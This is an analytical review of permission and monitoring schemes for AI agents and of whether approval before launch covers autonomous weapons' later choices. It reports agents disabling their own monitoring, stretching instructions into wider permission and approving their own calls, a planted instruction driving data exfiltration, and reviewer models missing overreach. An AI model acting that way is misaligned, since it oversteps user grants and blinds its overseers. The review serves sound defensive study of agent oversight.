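| Follow the redirect | Refused | The new address is out of scope |
| Submit a test login to api.example.com | Refused | This needs a POST request, which the client did not allow |
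| Send findings to an outside site | Refused | Neither the site nor the disclosure is permitted |

In the last case, an instruction planted on a tested page prompted the request. The check refuses the call because of where the data would go, so it doesn't need to detect the trick. The guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the monitor and the monitor records each one correctly.

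Refusing the redirect could still be a mistake, because the admin site may well belong to the client, who may have wanted it tested most of all. A contract could refer such cases to a person instead of refusing them. The contract also has no time window or limit per minute, so an agent could send all 10,000 requests in a burst that slows the client's site and still stay within its budget. David and colleagues treat rate limits as a possible extension.

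Agents also have to interpret instructions that nobody has turned into a contract. In October 2026 OpenAI reported two cases in which agents read routine instructions as giving them wider permission than intended, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

### Five ways to decide

Fixed rules are the simplest kind of check. They always return the same result for the same call, and planted text cannot change it. But a rule that blocks emails regardless of the task will block those the user asked for as well as those an attacker asked for.

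Rules derived from the task fit each job more closely. A program reads the user's request and works out which tools and arguments the agent should need. The limits it sets can be too narrow, too broad, or both. In AuthBench, a test of leading models, the models withheld access a task required while granting access it didn't need.

Asking a person brings in knowledge that the software lacks, but it takes up their attention. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) cites a finding by Anthropic that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted about 93% of permission prompts. Most of the requests may have been reasonable, so this does not prove that users were careless. But someone who has just approved 13 requests in a row may not read the fourteenth closely.

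Anthropic responded with an "auto mode", in which other models review the agent's actions. In its own test, the reviewers missed about nine of 52 actions (17%) in which an agent had gone too far. Outside researchers found miss rates of up to 81% in a harder test they designed, partly because 36.8% of actions fell outside what the reviewer checked. Both tests used selected cases, so neither measures the miss rate in everyday use. OpenAI offers developers a reviewer that works alongside the agent, so it may flag an action only after the agent has taken it. According to OpenAI's documentation page *Misalignment monitoring*, the reviewer can miss problems or flag legitimate activity, so developers should still require human approval for consequential actions.

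Yan (2026) compared three of these arrangements in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants supervised an agent through the same simulated day. One group approved or denied every action, another decided only the actions that a reviewing model referred to them, and a third wrote four standing rules in advance. Of the 18 actions, seven went beyond what the user had assigned. The model referred all seven, along with three of the 11 that the tasks required, so participants in that group made 10 decisions instead of 18.

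*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that the standing rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. One likely reason is that each rule covered a category of consequence, such as spending money, so a rule that let the agent book a requested airport ride would also let it buy something nobody requested. This is a weakness of broad categories and does not show that all advance rules fail. Eighteen actions are also too few to show how well the model would do against someone trying to fool it.

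The fifth method is to withhold the credential, the password or digital key that a service requires. In some designs, a separate custodian holds all the credentials, checks that the user has approved a particular operation, and carries it out itself. In the notation for permitted actions, the other four methods determine what belongs to A(s), while withholding a credential shrinks the agent's capability, C(s). An agent without the key to the payroll database can't open it even if an attacker's text persuades it to try, unless it finds another way in.

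### Giving each task its own permissions

Many companies give an agent every credential that an employee in the same role might ever need. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested an alternative that issues credentials separately for each task. The agent gets a permission only if its department may hold it, a classifier predicts from the task's description that the task needs it, and no rule forbids combining it with its other permissions.

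Noyan used 600 invented tasks at a fictional company with six departments. The 15 permissions were each worth one to three points according to risk, for a total of 31. Noyan trained a small language model as the classifier on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. Compared with granting all 15 permissions every time, the department limits alone removed 27.9% of the risk points. Adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%.

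Noyan acknowledges that the measure is flawed because it also counts the removal of permissions that the task needed, so a system that refused everything would score 100%. The classifier by itself left each task with permissions worth 4.9 points on average, of which only 0.5 were unnecessary. The tasks therefore needed an average of at least 4.4 of the 31 points, so a perfect system could have removed no more than about 86%. The reported 84.4% is close to that maximum partly because the classifier withheld a needed permission in 21% of tasks.

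Before the experiments, Noyan set a standard for real use. Fewer than 10% of tasks could be blocked by a missing permission, and average precision, the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed, had to be at least 0.90. No version met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger commercial model, blocked only 11% of tasks at its standard setting but granted an unnecessary permission in 42%, compared with 23% for the small classifier.

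Some of the remaining errors came from how the permissions were defined. A single permission covered reading any database, whether it held records of office supplies or salaries, and it accounted for 34% of the risk from unnecessary grants. Noyan suggests splitting it by how sensitive the data are. The classifier will also grant too much if someone has tampered with the task's description. Because it decides before the task starts, an agent that finds halfway through that it needs another source has to stop and ask for a new permission.

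### What 21 proposals and five products offer

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed systems that let individual users set an agent's permissions, and identifies three recurring aims. Low effort means users don't have to write complicated rules or answer constant prompts. Formal specification means the rules have a precise mathematical or logical meaning. Deterministic enforcement means no AI model judges whether a call complies, so the same call under the same rules always gets the same answer.

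Twelve proposals aimed for low effort, 11 for formal specification and 12 for deterministic enforcement, but none fully achieved all three. Of the 12 low-effort systems, five also had deterministic enforcement and two had formal specifications. The aims are hard to combine because rules are easiest to state in plain English, and turning English into precise logic usually takes an expert or a language model. Michael and Roesner nevertheless think a system could combine all three, since many already combine two. Prudentia, one of the closest, has formal rules and deterministic enforcement but relies on asking the user frequent questions.

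None of the proposals included a proof that the enforcement code works correctly. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and leaving this out is a serious omission for tasks that last for days.

Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. These mostly either asked the user about everything or gave the user little control. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission, and users could not grant it in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no such permissions to set, and it opened Gmail freely.

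Claude's "Needs approval" setting was misleading. Users could apply it to a tool, but Claude sometimes approved a call itself, such as creating an email draft, without telling them. The product thus let the agent act alone where the user had required human approval. A draft does little harm, but users could stop Claude from approving its own calls only by blocking the tool. In Cowork, a session kept any folder access it had received, and the researchers found no way to revoke it within the app. Codex was clearer, because its automatic review was off by default and users could turn it on or off, though only for all tools at once. Companies revise these products often, so the details may have changed since June.

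### Training a model to use less

All of these systems act on calls that a model has already proposed. Tu and Tu instead tried to make the model propose fewer excessive calls. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model with about four billion parameters, on 1,500 tasks involving command lines and tools connected through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

A separate program rated each action from 0 to 1 on six dimensions: changing data, running code, reaching outside the system, reading secrets, affecting many things at once, and leaving lasting changes. It kept the highest rating on each dimension during a run, z, and compared it with the level the task required, z_req:

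excess = max(z − z_req, 0)

For example, if the task is to read a bug report and suggest a fix, the required level for changing data is zero. An agent that edits the code has exceeded that level, even if the fix is correct. Training rewarded agents for finished tasks and sound evidence, and penalized them for exceeding the required level. The largest penalty was for attempting actions that the program had to block.

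Tu and Tu then ran the original and trained models 2,896 times each on 500 new tasks. They counted a run as a "safe success" if the model completed the task properly without using excess authority. The safe success rate rose from 64.36% to 98.48%, while runs that succeeded but used excess authority fell from 132 (4.56%) to 23 (0.79%).

Most of the improvement in safe success therefore came from greater competence. The original model failed about 31% of runs outright, and the trained one failed less than 1%. Restraint also improved, with the share of successful runs that used excess authority falling from 6.6% to 0.8%. But these results come from the most stable of three training runs. On a smaller set of tasks, the other two reached about 86% safe success, compared with nearly 98% for the chosen run.

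The restraint also transferred poorly to unfamiliar tests. ToolPrivBench measures whether an agent uses a more powerful tool than it needs, for instance after a weaker one fails temporarily. The original model did so in 45.2% of cases and the trained one in 45.0%. Training on 400 more tasks, half of them in the style of that benchmark, lowered the rate to 38%. Tu and Tu conclude that training should complement permission checks, not replace them. Training changes which actions a model tends to propose, but not what the agent is able or permitted to do.

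### Permitted calls, forbidden result

A permission system can check every call correctly and still allow a forbidden result. Permission to read a salary file and permission to send email are each harmless in many tasks, but an agent with both can email the salaries to a competitor. Surapani and colleagues point out that an assistant with access to a calendar, location data, email and contacts can also infer things that no single source contains. For example, a calendar might show that two executives are away on the same day, and their receipts might show that both flew to the city where a rival has its headquarters. The assistant could infer that the companies are discussing a merger, even though neither record mentions one.

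Since s includes the agent's history, one remedy is to remove external email from A(s) once the agent has read the salary file. The system then needs a way to identify which later messages contain salary data, because an agent can paraphrase a file without copying a word. Labeling everything the agent writes afterward as confidential is safer, but it also blocks harmless messages, such as a lunch invitation the user asks for next.

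The timing of permission checks also matters. Noyan's rules removed one permission from certain risky pairs before a task began, such as web requests from an agent that could also read databases. When Noyan tested these rules without the classifier, they blocked 57 legitimate tasks, including 31% of the data department's. Only one of the 57 needed both permissions. Checking only when an agent tries to use the second permission in a pair would avoid nearly all of these errors, but Noyan has not tested this.

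A history of one agent's calls is not enough when the dangerous combination is spread over several agents. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes examining what agents could do through one another before anyone switches them on. Parisel places a company's resources in a tree of divisions and departments and defines the distance between two of them as:

distance = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

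Here D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both, with the whole company at 0, and F is a sensitivity factor from 1 to 2. In Parisel's example, Finance and Engineering both belong to Operations, which is at depth 1. With F at 1.75, the distance between a sensitive resource in Finance and one in Engineering is about 0.22.

One agent can influence another if it writes something the other reads, or if the two can communicate directly. The analysis keeps such a link if the permissions involved are at least a chosen distance apart. It then treats each agent as having the permissions of every agent it can reach through these links. A system satisfies least autonomy if:

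- no agent's direct and reachable permissions are farther apart than a second chosen distance;
- someone has explicitly authorized every link;
- no two agents form a forbidden combination, such as one that wants access and can influence the one that approves it.

In one of Parisel's cases, an agent puts evidence into a review queue. A second agent reads the queue and decides whether to release a resource, which the first agent can then use. Each permission looks ordinary, but the first agent supplies the evidence for a decision about its own access. Someone reviewing the permissions one at a time could easily miss this.

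However, the distance threshold creates a blind spot. Parisel sets it at 0.22 in the example, and the link counts because the two agents' permissions reach from Finance into Engineering. If all their permissions were inside Finance, the largest distance would be about 0.05, so the analysis would drop the link and miss the same manipulation. Yet an employee who influences the approval of their own request within one department is a classic fraud risk. A lower threshold would catch this manipulation but also flag many harmless links. Parisel presents the method as a screen for finding where a company needs approval steps or narrower permissions, and illustrates it only with an invented company.

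An approval step has the same weakness if the reviewer sees only the latest call. A reviewer looking at an ordinary prompt to send an email cannot tell that the agent opened the salary file twenty calls earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an approval screen that links the request to the agent's earlier actions and shows their combined consequence.

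## Whether approval before launch covers choices made after it

A permission system can pause an AI agent before each tool call and ask a person. A munition beyond radio range has nobody to ask. A commander approves its launch, and an hour later it may attack a vehicle that no person has seen. People who think the commander's approval covers that attack usually argue roughly as follows:

1. People must exercise judgment over the use of force.
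2. They can exercise that judgment when they send the weapon.
3. Limits on area, time and targets make the weapon's effects foreseeable enough to judge at that point.
4. The approval therefore covers whatever the weapon chooses within those limits.

Few governments reject the first claim, so most of the dispute is about when people must exercise judgment and how much they can foresee. The conclusion also needs the assumption that judging a range of possible attacks counts as judging each attack in it.

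### The wider loop

Critics often say that autonomous weapons take people "out of the loop". The Dutch government has argued that the loop is wider than the last seconds of an attack, and that commanders exercise control while they plan it. Two Italian scholars who reject this "wider loop" view describe it in Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*

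Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, gives the most detailed defense of the view that approval before launch covers later choices. NATO's political leaders first approve broad sets of targets, such as ground forces or supply depots. Staff then study and validate targets, match them to weapons, and pass any restrictions to the attacking unit, which plans the mission in more detail. People have therefore made many decisions about what a weapon should hit before it is launched.

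For Roorda, the central decision is the one after which people can no longer influence the violence. A sniper makes it by pulling the trigger. With a cruise missile that operators can reprogram in flight, it comes when they can no longer do so. With a platform that hunts for tanks in a certain area, it comes when the platform launches, even if it fires its first munition much later.

Whoever approves the launch needs to know the current situation, how the weapon will behave, what may change before it strikes, how accurate the intelligence is, and what the orders and the law require. A commander who is not convinced that the effects will be lawful must cancel the launch or keep planning. More planning could mean shrinking the area, shortening the mission, choosing targets that look nothing like civilian objects, or setting up a perimeter. The weapon itself doesn't have to tell soldiers from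 civilians, because in Roorda's reading the law governs the results of an attack and not how the weapon achieves them. As a result, commanders may restrict a sophisticated weapon more than a simple one, because they find the sophisticated one harder to predict.

*Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) supports part of this with fieldwork. Ekelhof attended targeting courses and exercises and spoke with more than fifty military practitioners for research commissioned by the Dutch defense and foreign ministries. Intelligence staff arguably do 85 to 90% of targeting work, and they choose among targets at several stages, long before anyone fires. This is good evidence that people exercise a lot of judgment before launch, but it doesn't show that their judgment is enough. Ekelhof is more cautious than Roorda, concluding that autonomous technology could reduce human control but need not.

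According to Lieblich's *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion* (2016), the American lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher also think that people exercise their discretion early, when they program the weapon and when a commander decides to deploy it.

Deveraux (2026) makes a practical version of the argument in *A Human-Centric Framework*, published by the US Army War College in January 2026. Deveraux complains that the Pentagon's directive uses the word "appropriate" nearly two dozen times without telling commanders what they must do before using an autonomous weapon. The paper proposes that the Pentagon declare the requirement for human judgment satisfied by a lawful planning process run by staff trained and certified in these weapons. The staff would work through a checklist that includes flight paths, engagement areas and how long the weapon may operate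 without human contact. A division or joint task force might have to approve weapons that operate deep in enemy territory, while a brigade or battalion could approve less controversial ones. Commanders would remain responsible for unintended attacks and would have to report them.

These rules would give officers much clearer instructions than the word "appropriate" does. But Deveraux also wants to redefine the loop to include every consideration in a weapon's design and use. Under that definition, no weapon could count as outside human control, so requiring human control would rule nothing out. Even a careless staff would meet the requirement, and only the checklist would distinguish it from a careful one.

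### Targets that appear after launch

Amoroso and Tamburrini wrote their report for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an expert group that campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons. They accept that planning may give people enough control over an attack on a known target in a known place. They object in the case of targets of opportunity, because if nobody knows which vehicle the weapon will find, nobody can check during planning whether that vehicle is military or who is standing next to it. Loitering makes this worse, because the conditions that justified the launch may change while the weapon is searching.

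NATO's own process supports the objection. Roorda explains that people may approve a whole set of targets, such as a type of enemy vehicle, before studying any particular target in it. When such a vehicle turns up, staff must collect more data on it, and someone with authority over engagements must approve the attack. A tank-hunting platform that fires without contacting anyone skips both steps. The planning process that is supposed to replace control after launch therefore includes a check after launch, at the point where Amoroso and Tamburrini say it is needed. Roorda partly recognizes the problem and suggests limiting operations that lead to dynamic targeting as one way to reduce uncertainty.

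Suppose a commander launches 40 munitions, each with a 2% chance of attacking a civilian vehicle by mistake. Each munition looks fairly safe by itself, but if the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. Even with a good forecast, the commander can foresee only that the launch will probably hit a civilian vehicle, not which one, where, or with how many people inside. If the munitions share a software flaw, the mistakes will tend to happen together, so a launch is more likely to cause none but also more likely to cause several.

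Amoroso and Tamburrini don't conclude that a person must choose every target. They describe five levels of control and would let states agree on exceptions to the stricter ones:

| Level | Division of work | When they would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses | By default |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | For targets known in advance, or for unplanned ones where a person has confirmed that no civilians are present |
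| 4 | Software selects and attacks, and a person can stop it | For defending occupied sites and vehicles |
| 5 | Software selects and attacks with no further human involvement | Never |

The ban on level 5 rules out advance approval even where the case for it is strongest, such as for a radar-hunting weapon over an empty desert. Amoroso and Tamburrini criticize stricter proposals because these might ban weapons that lawyers have long accepted, yet their own ban would apparently cover the decades-old Harpy. Level 3 also needs a working radio link, so jamming would stop attacks at that level. And it does not guarantee careful judgment, since a Patriot operator approved the shot that destroyed the British Tornado in 2003.

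*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) is more permissive, arguing that the duty to distinguish civilians from military targets limits when and where commanders may use autonomous weapons but cannot justify a blanket ban on them. This is compatible with much of Amoroso and Tamburrini's objection. If a weapon's effects are impossible to foresee in a crowded city but easy to foresee on the open sea, advance approval could fail in the city and still work at sea.

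### The comparison with shells and missiles

Supporters of advance approval often point out that people have always lost control of weapons before impact. A gunner can't recall an artillery shell. A cruise missile flying 1,000 km at 800 km/h takes 75 minutes, during which a market could open beside its target. A law requiring human judgment until impact would forbid both weapons.

The United States made the artillery comparison in a 2018 paper for the UN talks, which Deveraux quotes. In the paper's example, an autonomous system can operate only inside an enemy headquarters complex. Because the whole complex is a military objective, using the system there would be "analogous to the use of other weapons, like artillery". The comparison is persuasive in this case because the commander would already have judged every building in the complex to be a lawful target. It is much less persuasive for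 a valley that contains both tanks and farms. Artillery crews know roughly where their shells will land, so they can estimate who is nearby, whereas a commander who sends a weapon to search the valley approves only a description of the target.

Homing missiles are a closer comparison because their seekers also pick out an object after launch, but they usually search a small area soon after someone has located the target. The comparison with older weapons therefore refutes the claim that people must keep control until impact, but it doesn't settle how much may change after they lose control. More can change while a munition searches a province than while a homing missile searches a small area.

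### Discretion fixed in advance

Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016), in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, raise a more radical objection, which would apply even if a commander could foresee the effects well. They argue that autonomous weapons are unlawful because of a duty that officials have in peacetime. An official with discretion must consider each case and may not decide all of them beforehand. Lawyers call breaking this rule "fettering" one's discretion. Dworkin's sergeant would do so by deciding in January which soldiers to send on every patrol that year.

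Lieblich explained the reasoning to government experts in Geneva in April 2016. States at war exercise power over individuals, including foreign civilians, so they owe those people something like the consideration an administrator owes a citizen. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires "constant care" to spare civilians, which Lieblich interprets as a duty to keep exercising discretion until the last moment before an attack. An algorithm written months earlier can't do this, because it treats the person in its path as an instance of a category and can't adjust when the situation differs from what its programmers expected.

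Lieblich anticipated several replies. If Schmitt and Thurnher say that the programmers exercised discretion, they only confirm that nobody exercises it when the weapon attacks. If they say that the commander did, Lieblich answers that a commander probably can't predict what a complex weapon will do, and a weapon simple enough to predict would be too crude to apply the law. Programming the weapon to freeze in complex situations doesn't help either, because recognizing that a situation is complex takes discretion.

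The dilemma is weaker than it looks. A Harpy is predictable and crude, but it may not need to apply the law in a sophisticated way if its users send it over a desert with no civilians, where a simple test is enough. The point about freezing is stronger. A weapon can stop when its classifier's confidence is low, but a problem may produce no such warning, as with the fogged lens at the checkpoint.

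Administrative law is also less strict than the objection suggests. Lieblich cites *British Oxygen*, a British case reported in 1971. A ministry that gave grants for industrial equipment had a policy of paying nothing for items that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had bought a huge number of gas cylinders at about £20 apiece, and it argued that the ministry had fettered its discretion. The House of Lords sided with the ministry, holding that officials could follow a general rule provided they were willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

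That principle suggests a narrower restriction than a complete ban. Fixing a rule in advance is acceptable if new information can still change the result. A munition with a radio link partly meets this condition, because an operator who sees a school bus can call off the attack. A munition without one can respond only to the kinds of information its designers planned for. In either case, the person about to be hit cannot object, but neither can a sniper's target.

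Lieblich's argument also rests on a dated assumption that advanced armies will mostly use these weapons against armed groups in failing states, where a foreign army has power over civilians much as a government does. Much of the reported use so far has been in Ukraine, in a war between two states. Lieblich separately argues that even on battlefields without civilians, someone must still determine whether a particular soldier is wounded or has surrendered. That argument applies to weapons that attack people, as those near Bakhmut reportedly did, but has much less force against weapons that attack unoccupied radars.

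Bassok (2020), in *The Soldier as an Autonomous Weapon*, disputes the contrast between machines and soldiers. Bassok borrows the philosopher Joseph Raz's account of an order as an exclusionary reason, meaning a reason to set aside one's own assessment of what to do. A soldier is supposed to obey an order without reconsidering whether it is good policy, and must refuse only if it is manifestly unlawful. If soldiers don't exercise an administrator's discretion either, autonomous weapons can't be unlawful for lacking it. Bassok still sees an emotional difference, since a soldier may be appalled enough to refuse an order that lawyers have cleared.

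### What the approval leaves unfinished

In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) rejects parts of both positions. Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its target is a military objective. Sari divides this duty into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target is legally a military objective, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one examined in the first three tasks.

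When a crew launches a Harpy, people have already settled the legal question by deciding that hostile air-defense radars are military objectives and loading the radars' signatures into the munition. The munition performs much of the other three tasks. Nobody could have completed the last task, confirming the target, before launch because there was not yet a particular radar to confirm, so the approval covers only the category of target.

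Courts and military manuals support the idea that approving a category or an area is not enough. In the case of the Bosnian Serb general Dragomir Milošević, the appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia rejected an attempt to justify attacks by the character of the zones where they took place. Sari reports that Danish and Norwegian manuals say putting a target on an approved list does not complete the duty to verify it. Norway's also requires forces to identify a person again after losing sight of them. If the same rule applied to vehicles, the earlier approval would not be enough for the drone that lost sight of its truck behind a warehouse.

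The ICRC draws a different lesson from the need for verification. In a 2026 paper that Sari discusses, it says machines may perform technical tasks but people must make the legal judgments. Since people are no longer involved once the weapon is active, they must judge every possible strike in advance, for the whole area and period. This is in effect a very strict version of the case for advance approval. The ICRC wants small areas, short periods and easily recognized targets because nobody could make such a judgment under other conditions.

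Sari replies that even a strict assessment at launch can't classify an object that nobody has found. If only a person may classify targets, then no weapon that selects its own targets could be lawful, a conclusion Lieblich and Benvenisti accept but the ICRC does not. Sari would give up the rule that people must make every legal assessment. The Protocol imposes the duty on people, but in Sari's view it doesn't dictate which tools they use to fulfill it. A machine may make the remaining assessments if it can meet the standard the law sets for people. Where people could feasibly verify the target with more confidence, they must do so, other things being equal.

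For a weapon like the Harpy, the two views differ little in practice. If every signal that matches the library comes from a hostile radar, confirming the match adds almost no legal judgment. The views differ more for Sari's second example, a hypothetical weapon based on the Israeli SPICE-250 bomb, which can recognize targets from images. Sari imagines it searching for mobile air defenses and self-propelled guns, ranking what it finds and choosing which to attack. It would recognize them by learned visual features that are only proxies for what makes them lawful targets, so it could mistake a well-made decoy or an unusual civilian truck for one.

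Someone also has to set the confidence level required for the weapon to attack, and armies disagree about the legal standard. Norway's manual requires that a target be more likely than not to be lawful, while the French and Spanish manuals require "reasonable certainty". A programmer could code Norway's standard as any probability above 50%, but the French and Spanish standard gives no number. Sari thinks no fixed figure is right, because the necessary certainty depends on the military advantage and the risk of a mistake. A commander who sets one threshold before launch does not yet know either of these for the target the weapon will find.

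The same problem affects the duty to avoid excessive civilian harm. Nobody can weigh that harm against the military advantage before knowing what the weapon will attack and what surrounds it. Sari describes three ways to deal with this. The weapon could send its findings to a person, which slows the attack and requires a communications link. It could make the comparison itself, which almost all experts think current AI can't do well enough. Or it could break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians. The last option is the most practical without a link, but a weapon that also avoided all harm to civilian property would rarely attack in a town, where a parked car or a shop is nearly always nearby.

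Sari thus agrees with the critics that approval before launch is not enough, but does not accept that a person must make the remaining decisions. On this view, the first claim in the argument for advance approval is too strong, and so is its conclusion. The commander's approval doesn't automatically cover the weapon's later choices. Whether those choices are lawful depends on how well the weapon makes them and whether a person could feasibly have done better.

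### Judgment on the spot

Objections to advance approval assume that a person present at the moment of attack would improve the decision. Heller (2023) doubts that this person is as capable as critics of autonomous weapons suppose. These critics tend to imagine someone who perceives accurately, reasons well and is immune to fear and anger, but decades of psychological research have found that real people are not like this.

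In August 2009, a US Army Ranger platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were closing in. Snipers with high-powered scopes reported enemy movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ray Ramos, who was leading the Rangers, authorized them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two fellow Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight. Ramos (2026) tells this story in *We Shot the Wrong People* as part of an argument against letting machines make such decisions alone.

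The story doesn't support that conclusion well. A trained person on the spot, with air support and radio contact, exercised judgment and still made the mistake. Every source had agreed, so Ramos had no obvious reason to hesitate. Ramos thinks software might have helped by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions. That supports giving people better information, but it doesn't show that a machine would have decided worse.

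Ramos's broader argument concerns settings like a ruined street, where a child crouching by the road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Ramos believes that soldiers can infer intent from such a scene while current AI only matches patterns, but accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. The claim about streets is plausible, but one mistaken engagement on a mountain can't test it. Testing it would require comparing people and machines on the same scenes, including people who had been fighting for twenty hours.

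The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, so a soldier may also decide not to shoot an enemy who is no immediate danger, much as Bassok's soldier may refuse an order that the lawyers have cleared. *Programmed to Obey* (2025) bases its case against autonomous weapons on this ability to hold back, and its objection would stand even if machines followed the rules better than soldiers do. A launch approval usually turns this legal permission into an instruction, so the weapon attacks whatever qualifies. Its users could program some restraint, such as ignoring lone soldiers, but only for cases they had anticipated. How often soldiers hold back is an empirical question, and fear or anger can also make them fire when they should not.

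The best time to make a judgment depends on what is being judged. Before launch, a commander may have lawyers, maps and time to think, but can't know what the weapon will meet. A person on the spot may see the target but be exhausted and have only seconds to decide. Questions that depend on settled facts, such as whether a type of radar is a military objective, are better answered during planning. But someone, or something, that can see the radar should judge whether there is a family beside it now.

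Being present also makes it easier to answer for a mistake. Ramos heard a panicked radio call and immediately told the commander, "it was my decision and my responsibility". An officer who approves a launch can accept responsibility in the same way, but first has to find out what the weapon did. After the reported test near Bakhmut, this required sending piloted drones to look.

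## Which replanning a system may do alone

An approval given before launch can cover some of a system's later choices without covering all of them. A natural way to start sorting those choices is by what changes:

| What changes | Drone or weapon | Software agent | Usual default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Flies around a storm | Reads a file from a backup server | Allowed |
| Timing | Arrives ten minutes late | Runs a report overnight | Allowed within a set window |
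| Sensor use | Switches to a heat camera | Opens a log to find an error | Allowed, unless it collects a new kind of data |
| Allocation | Two drones swap approved targets | Two agents swap batches of invoices | Allowed if the total stays the same |
| Substitution of a target | Attacks a different truck | Edits a file with a similar name | Ask |
| Class of target | Moves from tanks to trucks | Moves from invoices to contracts | Ask someone more senior |
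| Goal | Stops searching and guards a road | Corrects errors it was told to count | Ask, or forbidden |
| The limits themselves | Enlarges its own search area | Edits its own permissions | Forbidden |

The defaults get stricter toward the bottom because those changes leave less of the original decision in place. A new route still leads to the approved target, while a new goal discards the reason for the mission. A system that could widen its own limits would effectively have none. NATO defines autonomy as the ability to function "within parameters established by programming". In *Bounded Autonomy*, Schraagen concludes from this definition that an autonomous system cannot set its own parameters. Tightening a limit is usually harmless, as when a drone slows down in fog.

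But the kind of change is only a rough guide. Suppose a commander approves a strike on a factory for 3 a.m., when the building is empty. Delaying it until 9 a.m. changes only the timing, yet it could kill the whole morning shift. In contrast, a drone counting seals on a beach can photograph one seal instead of another without anyone minding.

### What the approving person relied on

A better criterion is to require new approval when a change alters a fact the approver relied on. The commander relied on the factory being empty, so a six-hour delay needs new approval but a six-minute delay does not.

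The person who approved a plan relied on a fact if they would have refused, or wanted to look again, had it been false. Let F be the list of such facts. The approval covers an action in situation s only if every fact in F is true in s and would stay true if the system took the action. An approval can therefore lapse even if the system keeps to the original plan. If a school bus parks beside the target, for example, the system needs new approval to continue.

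The rule should also cover facts that were never true, for example because the reconnaissance photo missed a school, since the approval is then as defective as when a fact changes. Favorable changes should not trigger a query. If the commander writes "no more than five people within 100 meters" instead of "five people within 100 meters", the weapon does not need to send a query when two of them leave.

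A longer list of facts also means more interrupted missions. Suppose the facts are independent and each has a 95% chance of still being true when the system arrives. All the facts on a list of three would then hold 86% of the time, but all those on a list of ten would hold only 60% of the time, so about 40% of missions with the longer list would be interrupted.

Most approvals don't come with a list. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) ran into this when they asked scientists what the Perseverance rover on Mars could change about their experiments. Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025) write in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* that users already know what they want, and "the trick is to get them to be upfront about it". Even a complete list may include facts that the system can't observe, such as the absence of friendly troops in a valley. Such facts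 need an expiry time instead of a sensor check.

The Department of Defense's directive applies much the same logic when it requires a new senior review of substantially modified autonomous weapons, though that review covers a weapon's design, not a single mission.

For AI agents, Zhou and Zhang distinguish between resolving a choice within a grant of permission and expanding the grant. Suppose a user lets an agent send a report to the contact at a partner company. The agent may get the contact's name, Alice, from a trusted directory. But if it followed an instruction in a retrieved document to send the report to Bob as well, it would expand the grant. Applying the criterion leads to the same result, because the user relied on the report going only to the partner's contact, whoever that was.

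### Where other considerations conflict

How much freedom a system should have also depends on whether people can reverse the change, how severe a mistake would be, how old the information is, and whether the system can ask anyone. These considerations often conflict.

A drone may have to leave its geofence to avoid a helicopter. Leaving changes a fact that the aviation authority relied on, so under the criterion the drone should ask first, but a collision would be severe and there is no time to ask. The authority can resolve this by approving a narrow exception beforehand that lets the drone cross the boundary by the shortest distance that avoids the collision and requires it to return afterwards.

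The system's information also gets older while it waits for approval. If an operator takes three minutes to approve an attack on a truck moving at 30 km/h, the truck may be 1.5 km away by the time the answer arrives. The operator can attach conditions, such as "only if it is still on the open road", but then the weapon has to make the last check.

An agent should sometimes ask again before acting because its approval is old, even when no known fact has changed. For example, an agent may be about to delete exactly the 40 old files it was approved to delete three weeks ago. Someone may have started using one of them since. Deletion may be irreversible and asking takes little time, so the agent should ask. But people stop reading questions closely when they get them often.

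It is workable to apply the criterion first and let the other considerations add questions but never remove one. Otherwise the system could skip a question by classifying its own change as minor, and that classification may be wrong. Low severity and easy reversal still matter, but mostly when people write the limits. For example, a coordinator who knows that a search drone can fly back from a wrong turn has no reason to list its exact path among the facts.

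A system should first look for another adequate plan within its current permissions and request more permissions only if it finds none, as Zhou and Zhang recommend.

### A tank formation that scatters

Just Security describes a case that tests the criterion well. A brigade launches a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have split up to seek cover. May the swarm now hunt for the tanks one at a time?

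The tank formation met the directive's definition of a "specific target group" when the swarm took off, because it was "a discrete group of potential targets" and not a general class. Just Security says that hunting the tanks after they scattered would arguably break the chain of human judgment, even inside the original search area. It also says it is unclear whether the commander would be responsible for an unlawful attack, and asks the Pentagon to clarify the definition.

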